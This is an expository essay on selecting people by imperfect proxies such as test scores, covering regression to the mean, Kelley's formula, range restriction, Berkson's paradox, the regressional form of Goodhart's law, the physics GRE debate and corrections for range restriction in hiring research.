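The tables also leave out the mistaken rejections. Out of 1,000 applicants in the main example, 500 are capable, and the school admits 100 people, of whom 84 are capable. It rejects the other 416 capable applicants. The documentation for Niels Waller's program, which covers the same problem, reports both the "positive predictive value", which is the 84% success rate here, and the "sensitivity", the share of capable applicants who get in, which is only 17% here. Most of the 416 rejections are due to the shortage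 of places, since the school would have to reject 400 capable applicants even with a perfect test.

Taylor and Russell calculated their tables from the normal distribution, so the tables can't show the plateaus and reversals that heavy-tailed errors cause. They also assumed that applicants resemble the employees whose test results were used to calculate the correlation. That assumption is often wrong when the employer has already selected those employees.

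### Retakes and combined measures

Many colleges let applicants take a test several times and count only the best score. In the example, if everyone took the test twice with independent errors, the better of each applicant's two scores would be 34 points too high on average, even before the school selected anyone. The table compares this rule with others for a school that admits the top 10%.

| Rule | Overstatement | Average ability of those admitted |
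|---|---|---|
| One sitting | 63 | 612 |
| Best of two sittings | 81 | 618 |
| Average of two sittings | 35 | 624 |
| One sitting combined with grades | 43 | 620 |

Counting the better of two scores increases the overstatement but slightly improves the selection, because the larger of two errors varies less from person to person than a single error does. Its standard deviation is about 50 points instead of 60. The 34 points that everyone gains on average don't affect the ranking, and the school could subtract them. Averaging the two scores produces less overstatement and better selection than counting the better one, because it uses all the information in both.

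The best-score rule does more harm when some applicants take the test more often than others. With a cutoff of 650, an applicant with an ability of 600 has a 20% chance of passing in one sitting, 36% in two and 68% in five. A school that sees only the best score can't tell whether it reflects high ability or repeated attempts. The school would need to know the number of sittings to correct for them, and seeing all the scores would be better still.

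Averaging helps less if the same errors recur. An applicant who finds the test format confusing may lose points every time. If errors that recur at both sittings account for half of the error variance, averaging two scores lowers the overstatement only to 50 points, and the average ability of those admitted is 618, instead of 624 with independent errors.

A different kind of measure is less likely to repeat the test's errors. *Dropping Standardized Testing for Admissions Trades Off Information and Access* (Garg, Li and Monachou, 2020) shows that when ability and errors are normal and the errors are independent, a school should weight each measure in proportion to its precision, which is 1 divided by its error variance. Suppose the school also has high school grades, converted to the test's scale, with an error standard deviation of 80. The test then gets 64% of the weight and grades get 36%.

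An applicant with 700 on the test and 620 in grades has a combined score of 671. The combination has a reliability of 0.74, so the applicant's expected ability is 626. A test score of 700 alone gives an expected ability of 628. If grades were also 700, the expected ability would be 647, because a second high measure makes it less likely that the first was due to luck.

Coaching and gaming are different mechanisms, since they change the scores themselves instead of selecting among existing errors.

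### Equal scores from different groups

Kelley's formula moves each score toward the average of the applicant's group. With the earlier group averages of 450 and 550 and a reliability of 0.64, a score of 650 implies an expected ability of 578 for an applicant from the lower-scoring group and 614 for one from the higher-scoring group. If the school wanted an expected ability of at least 600, it would set the cutoff at 684 for the lower-scoring group and 628 for the higher-scoring group.

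The essay *Regression To The Mean Fallacies* calls this Kelley's paradox and describes it as stronger for more extreme scores, but whether it is depends on how reliable the test is for each group. If the reliabilities are equal, the gap in expected ability is the same at every score, here 0.36 × 100 = 36 points. If they differ, the gap changes with the score, because the school discounts one group's scores more heavily than the other's.

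Kelley's formula assumes that the groups really differ in average ability. But the gap in average scores could come from an error in the test. Suppose both groups have an average ability of 500, and the test understates ability by 50 points in one group and overstates it by 50 in the other. A score of 650 is 200 points above the first group's average score and 100 points above the second's. Expected ability is 628 for an applicant from the first group and 564 for one from the second, so the applicant from the lower-scoring group is now the better choice.

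The school should make opposite adjustments in the two cases, but the score distributions are identical, so it can't tell from the scores alone which case it is in.

The choice of target can also reverse the adjustment, so people who agree on all the facts about a test can still disagree about which way to correct its scores. The essay *Should Selective College Admissions be Test-Optional?* argues that SAT scores reflect family resources and school quality as well as talent, so a high score is a bigger accomplishment for some students than for others. If the target is how well prepared applicants are now, poor schooling may have lowered that preparation. If the target is talent, poor schooling is part of the error in the score, and the college should give disadvantaged applicants credit for overcoming it.

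### When the test measures one group less precisely

Groups can have identical abilities and still fare differently under a cutoff. Emelianov, Gast and colleagues (2020), in *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance*, study two groups with the same normal distribution of quality. The selector's estimates are unbiased for both groups but have a larger error for one of them. The error could be larger because an interviewer has less experience with candidates from that group, or because their performance varies more.

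If the selector uses one cutoff and accepts fewer than half of the candidates, the group whose scores have the larger error is over-represented. Its scores are more spread out, so more of them are very high. Its selected members are also weaker on average, because luck contributes more to their high scores. If the selector accepts more than half, the same group is under-represented, because it has more of the very low scores.

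Suppose the test's error has a standard deviation of 60 points for one group and 80 for another group of the same size. The table shows three ways of admitting about 3% of all applicants.

| Rule | Cutoffs (error 60, error 80) | Share admitted from each group | Average ability of those admitted | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common cutoff | 700, 700 | 2.3%, 3.9% | 652, 623 | 634 |
| Equal admission rates | 687, 712 | 3.1%, 3.1% | 645, 628 | 636 |
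| Equal expected ability at the cutoff | 677, 726 | 3.9%, 2.3% | 639, 634 | 637 |

With a common cutoff, 63% of the places go to the group with the larger error. If the school instead compares expected abilities, the two admission rates swap. Scores vary more in the group with the larger error, but expected abilities vary less, because the school discounts that group's scores more, so fewer of its members have an expected ability high enough to get in.

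Garg and colleagues find that a school that makes this correction under-admits the less precisely measured group, and that the members it does admit are still weaker on average, as in the last row of the table. So unequal error can favor or hurt the noisier group, depending on whether the school corrects its estimates.

The correction can hurt the most able applicants in the noisier group. An applicant with an ability of 700 has a 50% chance of passing the common cutoff of 700, whichever group they belong to. When the school compares expected abilities instead, that chance rises to 65% in the precisely measured group and falls to 37% in the noisier one. The school makes better decisions on average, but it rejects very able applicants in the noisier group more often because it has less information about them.

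Emelianov and colleagues prove that admitting each group at the same rate selects better candidates on average than a common cutoff does, unless the selector accepts exactly half of the candidates. In the table, this rule achieves about three-quarters of the gain from a full correction. It is also easier to apply, because the selector needs to know only which group each candidate is in, not how large the errors are.

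When all candidates face the same cutoff, stricter selection can lower the average quality of those selected. In one example, 40% of candidates have errors three times as variable as quality, while the rest have very small errors. Average quality is lower when 10% of candidates are accepted than when 30% are, because nearly everyone who passes the stricter cutoff comes from the group with large errors. Each group's errors are normal, but the combined distribution isn't log-concave, so the earlier guarantee that a higher score never implies lower expected quality doesn't apply.

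The proof requires that the groups have the same distribution of quality. Emelianov and colleagues also ran simulations with nearly 385,000 results from a 2009 entrance exam for Indian universities, treating the real marks as the target and adding artificial errors. Admitting men and women at equal rates raised the average real mark of those admitted by up to about 30% when the added errors were much larger for women. When the errors were similar, equal rates lowered the average by around 2% under strict selection, because more men had very high marks.

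### One cutoff or separate predictions?

The argument for separate predictions is that a school should use everything it knows. If equal scores imply different abilities, a school with a common cutoff rejects some applicants while admitting others it expects to do worse. The school also forms wrong expectations about the students it admits, who may then struggle without support.

The argument for a common cutoff is partly about fairness. Kelley's formula raises or lowers the estimate of each applicant's ability based on their group's average, which they don't control. Two applicants with identical records can therefore get different decisions if they come from different groups. The formula also works for any grouping that predicts ability, such as postcode, parents' income or high school. Each grouping can give a different estimate, and the statistics don't determine which one to use.

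A common cutoff is also harder to get wrong than separate predictions, which require estimates of each group's average and error variance. As the example with biased scores showed, a school that misunderstands why the averages differ will adjust in the wrong direction. In the United States, the Supreme Court's ruling against race-based affirmative action also limits how colleges can use group membership.

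A more precise test reduces the conflict. As reliability approaches 1, the weight on the group average falls to zero, so the prediction depends only on the applicant's own score. In the example with group averages of 450 and 550, applicants from different groups with equal scores differ in expected ability by 36 points when reliability is 0.64, but would differ by only 10 if it were 0.9.

### Do scores underpredict disadvantaged students?

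Researchers can check a test for bias by comparing the grades of students from different groups who had the same score. If the test understates one group's preparation, students in that group should earn better grades than others with the same score, a pattern called underprediction.

Friedman, Sacerdote and colleagues (2025), in *Standardized Test Scores and Academic Performance at Ivy-Plus Colleges*, made this comparison at several of the twelve "Ivy-Plus" colleges, which are the eight members of the Ivy League together with Chicago, Duke, MIT and Stanford. They used records of 14,620 students who entered between 2017 and 2023, and converted scores on the ACT, a rival test, to the SAT's scale of 400 to 1600. At an SAT score of 1400, the disadvantaged groups did slightly worse than other students, not better:

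| Group | Difference in first-year grade average (4-point scale) |
|---|---|
| Less advantaged high schools | −0.03 |
| Low-income families | −0.04 |
| First generation in college | −0.07 |
| Underrepresented minorities | −0.11 |

The difference for less advantaged high schools could easily be chance. Friedman and colleagues conclude that the scores have no "calibration bias", meaning that they don't underpredict the grades of less advantaged students. But the scores are not perfectly calibrated. In the same data, 100 extra SAT points predict a grade average about 0.11 higher, which is about the size of the difference for underrepresented minorities.

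Kelley's formula implies overprediction if the groups differ in average preparation and the test is unbiased within each. The data can't confirm that explanation, because they include only admitted students who chose to enroll. Admissions officers may have weighed other qualities differently for different groups, and conditions at college, such as having to work during term, could also lower grades. The results count against the claim that these tests understate how well disadvantaged students would do in their first year, but they don't show how well the same students would have done with better schooling.

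### How well do scores predict college results?

Friedman and colleagues found that test scores accounted for about 19% of the variation in first-year grades, including differences between colleges and years. High school grades accounted for 5%. Using both accounted for only 0.3 percentage points more than test scores alone. Students with a perfect score earned a first-year grade average 0.43 points higher than students from similar backgrounds who scored 1200.

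These figures correspond to a correlation of roughly 0.4 between scores and college grades, well below the 0.8 between scores and ability in the running example. The two correlations are not directly comparable, because grades are also a noisy measure of ability. If grades had a correlation of 0.6 with ability and their errors were unrelated to the test's, a test with a correlation of 0.8 with ability would have a correlation of only 0.48 with grades.

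Public universities have reported nearly the opposite. *Standardized Test Scores and Academic Performance at a Public University System* (Joyce, Afrouzi Khosroshahi and colleagues, 2026) covers a large urban system. Among students who entered between 2010 and 2019, a difference of one standard deviation in high school grades was four to six times as predictive of graduating within six years as the same difference in SAT scores. For students who entered between 2020 and 2024, predictions lost relatively little accuracy when the researchers left out test scores.

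Different outcomes may explain part of this. Finishing a degree takes persistence as well as academic skill, and high school grades partly reflect whether a student turned up to class. Friedman and colleagues also suggest that grade inflation has made high school grades less informative at the top, where many applicants are close to the maximum of 4.0. A proxy with a ceiling can distinguish between ordinary students but fail to distinguish between the applicants an Ivy-Plus college is considering.

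The College Board, which owns the SAT, reports more uniformly positive results. Its *Results and Key Takeaways from the National SAT Validity Study* covers more than 223,000 students at 171 colleges. According to *SAT Validity*, its list of newer studies, the digital SAT predicts college performance as well as the paper version did and adds information beyond high school grades. Another study, *Using SAT Math Scores to Identify Risk of Low Performance*, compares students who entered the same 57 colleges in 2018 and 2023. According to the College Board's summary, SAT Math scores more sharply distinguished students who failed, nearly failed or dropped their first math course from other students in the 2023 group, especially at more selective colleges.

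Better prediction doesn't always lead to much better selection. *Reassessing the Role of Standardized Tests in University Admissions* examines more than 13,000 applications to a master's program in public policy. Scores on the GRE, a test for graduate applicants, substantially improved predictions of first-year grades but only modestly improved the expected academic quality of the students the program would admit. For example, under the normal formulas, a test that raises the share of variation explained from 20% to 30% raises the correlation from 0.45 to 0.55. A program that admits half its applicants would then gain only 0.08 standard deviations in average performance, because most decisions stay the same.

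### Requiring or dropping the test

Colleges have drawn different conclusions from this evidence. Nearly all the selective colleges that still required tests made them optional during the pandemic, and by March 2025 eight of the twelve Ivy-Plus colleges had announced they would require them again. The University of California voted in 2020 to stop considering scores at all. Rothstein (2026), in *University of California Admissions and the SAT*, reports that a group of the university's faculty have recently called for it to reverse that decision, and notes that a public university has a different mission from the Ivy League colleges.

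Requiring a test gives a college more information about each applicant but excludes people who haven't taken it. Garg and colleagues show that the requirement can therefore raise or lower the average ability of admitted students. In their model, access to the test is unrelated to ability, and dropping the test raises the average when access is below a certain threshold.

The earlier example of a test combined with grades illustrates this threshold. Using grades alone, a school with places for 10% of all potential applicants could admit students with an average ability of 599. Requiring the test would raise that average to 620 if everyone could take it. But if fewer than about 54% of potential applicants had access to the test, requiring it would lower the average, because the harm from shrinking the pool would outweigh the benefit of the extra information.

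Garg and colleagues cite a finding by Hyman that for every ten poor students who take the SAT or ACT and score well enough for college, another five would score well enough but take neither test. Access among poor students who could score well enough would then be about two-thirds. This is above the threshold in the example, but a test requirement would still shut out the other third. In simulations based on applicants to the University of Texas at Austin, dropping the test improved both average ability and diversity in some cases and worsened both in others.

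Making the test optional adds another form of selection, because applicants decide whether to reveal their scores. At the Ivy-Plus colleges, students who submitted no score earned about the same first-year grades as students who submitted an SAT score of 1300. Friedman and colleagues also cite research suggesting that disadvantaged applicants sometimes withheld scores that would have helped them.

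The disagreement about tests may arise partly because the studies cover different students. Elaine Allensworth's study of Chicago students found that high school grades predicted graduation better than ACT scores. She told The Brown Daily Herald that it covered a general population of high school students, before colleges had selected among them. The Ivy-Plus study covered only students already admitted to some of the most selective colleges in the United States.

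## Does the proxy predict less among those selected?

The proxy's correlation with the target usually falls among those selected. If test scores and ability are jointly normal, a test with a correlation of 0.50 with ability among all applicants has a correlation of about 0.23 among the top 10% by score and 0.18 among the top 1%. But if the school selects on the test alone, a 10-point lead in score means the same expected lead in ability among those selected as among all applicants. If the school also weighs something else, such as research experience, the same lead in score can mean a smaller expected lead in ability among those it admits.

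### Range restriction

To see why the correlation falls, split the target into a predicted part and a leftover, W, as in the normal case:

V = a + bU + W

This derivation requires that the average target be a linear function of the proxy, so that W averages zero at every proxy value, and that W have the same variance at every proxy value. Neither the proxy nor W has to be normally distributed.

A school that selects on U alone changes neither the slope b nor the variance of W. It changes only how much U varies. Let k be the standard deviation of the proxy among those selected, divided by its standard deviation among all applicants. If we measure both quantities in standard deviations of the whole pool, b equals the correlation ρ, and W has a variance of 1 − ρ². Among those selected, the proxy accounts for ρ²k² of the target's variance and W still accounts for 1 − ρ². For a positive ρ, the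 new correlation is the square root of the proxy's share:

ρ(selected) = ρk/√(ρ²k² + 1 − ρ²)

If the proxy is normally distributed, k is 0.41 for the top 10% and 0.31 for the top 1%. The table shows the calculated correlations for two tests and the average ability of those selected, in standard deviations above the mean.

| Fraction kept | Correlation, first test | Average ability, first test | Correlation, second test | Average ability, second test |
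|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.50 | 0 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Top half | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Top 10% | 0.23 | 0.88 | 0.48 | 1.40 |
| Top 1% | 0.18 | 1.33 | 0.38 | 2.13 |
| Top 0.1% | 0.15 | 1.68 | 0.33 | 2.69 |
| One in a million | 0.11 | 2.47 | 0.24 | 3.96 |

The second test is the one in the earlier admissions example, where expected ability rises by 0.64 points per point of score. Scores have a standard deviation of 100 points among all applicants but only 41 among the top 10%, so the differences in ability that they predict shrink from a standard deviation of 64 points to 26. The unpredictable differences stay at 48, so the school can predict each pupil's ability as accurately as before.

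A correlation therefore depends on the group of people tested as well as on the test. If a researcher studied only the top 10% and the bottom 10% by score, the first test's correlation would rise from 0.50 to 0.72, but the slope would stay the same.

Selection doesn't always narrow the proxy's range, either. If the proxy has an exponential distribution, its values above any cutoff vary exactly as much as those in the whole pool, so k is 1. If the relationship is also a straight line with constant scatter, the correlation stays the same however strict the selection.

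The formula can fail if the scatter in ability changes with the score. For the nine applicants, it predicts that the correlation will fall from 0.71 to 0.38 among the three admitted, but it actually falls to 0.50. Average ability follows a straight line in that example, but the scatter is zero at the highest possible score because only one level of ability can produce that score.

### How slowly does the correlation fade?

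El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that when the target and the error are independent and normal, the correlation among the top fraction p shrinks to zero as p does. For very small p it is approximately

1/(ε√(2 ln(1/p) − ln ln(1/p²) − ln 2π))

where ε is the standard deviation of the error divided by that of the target. The square root approximates the cutoff z, in standard deviations of the proxy. The result is the limit of the range restriction formula, because the values above a high normal cutoff have a standard deviation of about 1/z.

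They describe this decline as extremely slow, which is true far out in the tail. The first test has a correlation of 0.15 among the top 0.1%, and the school would have to keep only about one applicant in ten trillion to halve that. But the early decline is fast. Rejecting the bottom half of the pool cuts the correlation from 0.50 to 0.33.

The average target among those selected rises steadily as selection gets stricter, as El-Mhamdi and Hoang show in a plot for an error 1/256 as variable as the target. They consider a selector "essentially fine" while the fraction kept is above roughly exp(−1/(2ε²)), where ε is the error's standard deviation divided by the target's. That limit is 12% when the overall correlation is 0.9 and about one in 50 billion when it is 0.99. At these limits, the correlation among those selected is still between 0.65 and 0.7, and under normality it never reaches zero.

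### Is the regressional type Goodhart's law?

The online post *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* argues that the proxy does not predict less among those selected. It assumes that proxy and target are imperfectly correlated, that the target tends to rise with the proxy, and that none of the other three types of Goodhart effect is present. Under these conditions, a seven-foot basketball player is better on average than one of 6 feet 3 inches. Height was a decent but imperfect measure of ability before anyone selected on it, and it is no worse among the very tall, so the statistical regularity has not collapsed.

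The post mentions in passing that correlations usually fall under range restriction, but its author doubts that Garrabrant had this in mind. It then offers two broader definitions of Goodhart's law, G3 and G4, that might cover the regressional type. Under G3, attempts to optimize a target through an imperfect but correlated proxy will often fail. G4 adds the requirement that they fail by more than the imperfect correlation implies. The author prefers G4 because "Goodhart" suggests that something unexpected has gone wrong, and imperfect results are expected from an imperfect measure.

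Manheim replied in the comments that much of his later work concedes or addresses such points. He noted that his paper with Garrabrant makes the connection to the tails coming apart clearer, but he did not argue the case further. The post's author partly anticipates that connection, accepting that the regressional type could be a sensible category if highly correlated quantities lose more under selection than people naively expect.

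The two sides judge a proxy by different criteria. The post uses the slope, which is how much a selector gains by choosing a higher proxy value. Manheim and Garrabrant's definition, like El-Mhamdi and Hoang's analysis, uses the strength of the statistical relationship among the cases selected. If the relationship is linear with constant scatter, the post is right about the slope, and the correlation falls only because the selector has removed most of the variation. When a school admits students by a test score, it would be odd to say the test has stopped working because the correlation is lower among those admitted.

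However, the post's only assumption, that the target rises with the proxy, is too weak to support its conclusion. In the earlier example of lucky breaks, expected ability rose at every score but levelled off, so extra points at the top predicted almost no extra ability. The error was independent of ability, so the case is regressional, yet the test still became a worse measure at the top in the post's own sense.

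G4 therefore excludes only some cases of regressional Goodhart. When proxy and target are jointly normal, selection achieves the fraction of the possible gain that the correlation implies, with no further shortfall. With lucky breaks, selecting the top 1% achieved 38% of the possible gain at a correlation of 0.71, compared with the 71% expected under joint normality.

### Admitting on a sum of two measures

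Universities rarely select on a test alone. Suppose a university adds each applicant's test score, A, to a rating of research experience, B, and admits those with the highest totals. Suppose also that A and B are independent and normal in the whole pool, each with a standard deviation of 1. An applicant with a weak score can then get in only with a strong research record, so the two measures become negatively correlated among those admitted, an effect known as Berkson's paradox.

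To calculate the correlation, consider the sum A + B and the difference A − B, which are independent and both have a variance of 2. Selecting on the sum reduces its variance to 2k² and leaves the variance of the difference at 2. The covariance of A and B is a quarter of the gap between these variances, or −(1 − k²)/2. Each measure has a variance of a quarter of their total, or (1 + k²)/2. Dividing gives

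correlation of A and B among those admitted = −(1 − k²)/(1 + k²)

If the two measures are uncorrelated in the whole pool, their correlation among admitted students is −0.47 when the university admits the top half, −0.71 when it admits the top 10% and −0.82 when it admits the top 1%. Even if their correlation in the whole pool were 0.3, it would be −0.52 among the top 10%.

Now suppose that performance at university is A + B plus luck. In the whole pool, a test score one standard deviation higher goes with one more unit of performance. Among the top 10%, the same difference in test score also goes with 0.71 units less research experience on average, so performance rises by only 0.29 units. Selection has changed the slope, which selection on the test alone would not have done. The test scores still have 76% of their original standard deviation, so a researcher who checked only their spread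 could miss the problem.

A university would be wrong to drop the test because of this weak relationship. Selecting the top 10% on the test and research experience together gives an average performance 2.48 units above the mean, compared with 1.75 when selecting the same fraction on research experience alone.

The relationship can even turn negative if the university gives the test too much weight. Suppose a unit of test score were worth only half a unit of performance, but the university still weighted the two measures equally. Among the top 10%, performance would then be 0.21 units lower for each extra unit of score. *Can the GRE predict valued outcomes?* discusses a study of men in science and engineering doctorates at four state universities, where those who left had averaged 742 on the quantitative GRE and those who finished had averaged 723. The article objects that almost nobody in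 these selective programs had a low score. Range restriction alone would not reverse the slope, but giving the test too much weight could.

### The GRE and physics doctorates

The same problem arises in a dispute over whether physics departments should use the GRE. Miller, Zwickl and colleagues (2019), in *Typical physics Ph.D. admissions criteria limit access to underrepresented groups*, examined 3,962 students who entered 24 doctoral programs between 2000 and 2010, about 13% of all entrants to American physics doctorates in those years. They estimated how the odds of finishing (the chance of finishing divided by the chance of not finishing) varied with college grades and with quantitative, verbal and physics GRE scores. They also included each student's gender, race and citizenship in the model, and grouped the programs into three tiers by rank.

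The physics score was not statistically significant in any of Miller and colleagues' four models, and the quantitative score was significant in two. Among Americans, students at the 90th percentile in physics were 7 percentage points more likely to finish than those at the 10th. For the quantitative score, the difference was 12 points for women and 9 for men. They concluded that below-average scores do not imply a below-average chance of a doctorate. They also noted that a minimum score of 700, which is common, excludes a larger share of women than of men. Women made up 20% of American physics test takers but only 11% of those above 700.

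Weissman (2020), in *Do GRE scores help predict getting a physics Ph.D.?*, replied that the data support the opposite conclusion. Part of his criticism is that the model included both the quantitative and physics scores, which had a correlation of 0.55. Including both splits their effect and makes the estimate for each less precise. He compares this to predicting people's height from the sizes of their left and right shoes. Neither size would seem to matter once the model included the other, but dropping both would make the prediction much worse.

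Weissman combined the two scores and estimated an effect 4.5 times its standard error, far above the usual threshold of about 2 for statistical significance. Among Americans, the odds of finishing were roughly twice as high at the 90th percentile of the combined score as at the 10th, which is equivalent to a 75% chance of finishing rather than 60%. The effect of college grades was slightly smaller. His calculation is approximate because it uses rounded published figures.

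Weissman's other main criticism is that comparing students within the same tier makes the GRE look less useful than it is, an instance of Berkson's paradox. Students with low scores who enter a top program probably have unusually good research experience or references, which the model did not include. In the extreme case, if every student in a tier had the same predicted chance of finishing, no admissions measure could predict who finished within that tier, however informative it was among applicants. He gives the example of the decathlon, where long-jump and hurdles performances are probably positively correlated in the general population but strongly negatively correlated among Olympic competitors.

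In *Response to comment on “Typical physics Ph.D. admissions criteria limit access”*, Miller, Zwickl and colleagues (2020) removed the tiers and fitted a model that allowed for differences between individual programs. The physics score had almost the same effect as before and narrowly missed significance (P = 0.06). They took this as evidence that the tiers had not distorted their results. But they measured each score relative to the student's program average, so they were still comparing students admitted to the same program. As Weissman objected in an updated version of his comment, this makes the grouping finer instead of removing it. He also objected that they had tested the physics score, although the quantitative score was the better predictor.

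The response was more convincing about the range of physics scores. The middle half of the students spanned 43 percentile points, compared with 49 for everyone who took the test intending to study physics. For the quantitative score, Miller and colleagues said the students' range was about two-thirds of the test takers', but in their own table it is less than half, at 10 points compared with 22.

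Their comparison of models also gives some support to Weissman. Removing all three GRE scores made the model clearly worse for the full sample and slightly worse for Americans as a whole. It made little difference for American men, and for American women the model with grades alone was the best they tried. The sample included only 402 American women, too few to show that the GRE does not predict their outcomes.

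Studies of programs that ignored the GRE in admissions avoid much of this problem, but their results conflict. In *The GRE over the entire range of scores lacks predictive ability*, Sealy, Saunders and colleagues (2019) studied a biomedical program at Vanderbilt University for students from underrepresented groups. The students' scores ranged from the 1st to the 91st percentile, and the researchers found no association between scores and success. Weissman cites a 1993 study of a psychology program that also hadn't selected on the GRE, where scores correlated at 0.55 to 0.70 with performance in courses such as statistics. The GRE may predict coursework well but completion of a doctorate poorly, and how well it predicts either may differ between fields.

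Physics departments had to decide whether to use the GRE before researchers had settled the question. The American Association of Physics Teachers' *Statement on Use of GRE for Admission to Graduate Physics Programs* cites the 2019 study and urges departments to stop using the test. A letter in Physics Today, *The usefulness of GRE scores*, replies that the study does not show that the scores lack predictive power. Weissman suggested randomly assigning willing departments to use or ignore the GRE, then following their students. Miller and colleagues answered that volunteers could bias such a trial and that improving mentoring and departmental climate would be a better use of resources.

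### When corrections are too large

Researchers can correct a correlation for range restriction by using the formula with 1/k in place of k. But the correction depends on an accurate estimate of k, which employers often lack because they know how much scores vary among their employees but not among their applicants.

Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, argue that such corrections have often been much too large. In most studies of hiring tests, the people tested are current employees, whom the employer chose in some other way, such as by interview. Selection then narrows the range of test scores only indirectly. If an employer hires the top 30% by interview and interview ratings correlate at 0.5 with test scores, the standard deviation of test scores falls by only about 10%. Hiring the top 30% by test score would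 reduce it by almost half.

Researchers nevertheless took correction factors from the few studies that had tested applicants and applied them to all the others. A European review of cognitive ability tests estimated the factor from 20 of its 120 studies, although 78% of the 120 had tested current employees. The corrections, which also accounted for errors in measuring job performance, raised the average correlation from 0.29 to 0.62.

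An influential American analysis assumed that test scores varied 1.5 times as much among applicants as among employees. In a later set of 264 similar studies, the ratio was 1.06. For an observed correlation of 0.30, the larger ratio gives a corrected correlation of 0.43 and the smaller 0.32. Sackett and colleagues conclude that most of the hiring methods that ranked highly before still do, but with correlations 0.10 to 0.20 lower. They recommend making no correction in studies of current employees unless a credible estimate of the range is available.

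Oh, Le and Roth (2023) challenged that advice in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*. One reason for caution is that a small change in range can accompany a larger fall in correlation. Suppose the test and the interview each have a correlation of 0.40 with job performance among applicants, and the employer again hires the top 30% by interview. The correlation between test and performance falls to 0.30 among those hired, because those with weak test scores tend to have interviewed unusually well for their scores. Correcting for the 10% fall in the spread of test scores raises it only to 0.33. To recover the original 0.40, a researcher would also need to know how the interview ratings varied among applicants and how they related to test scores and performance.
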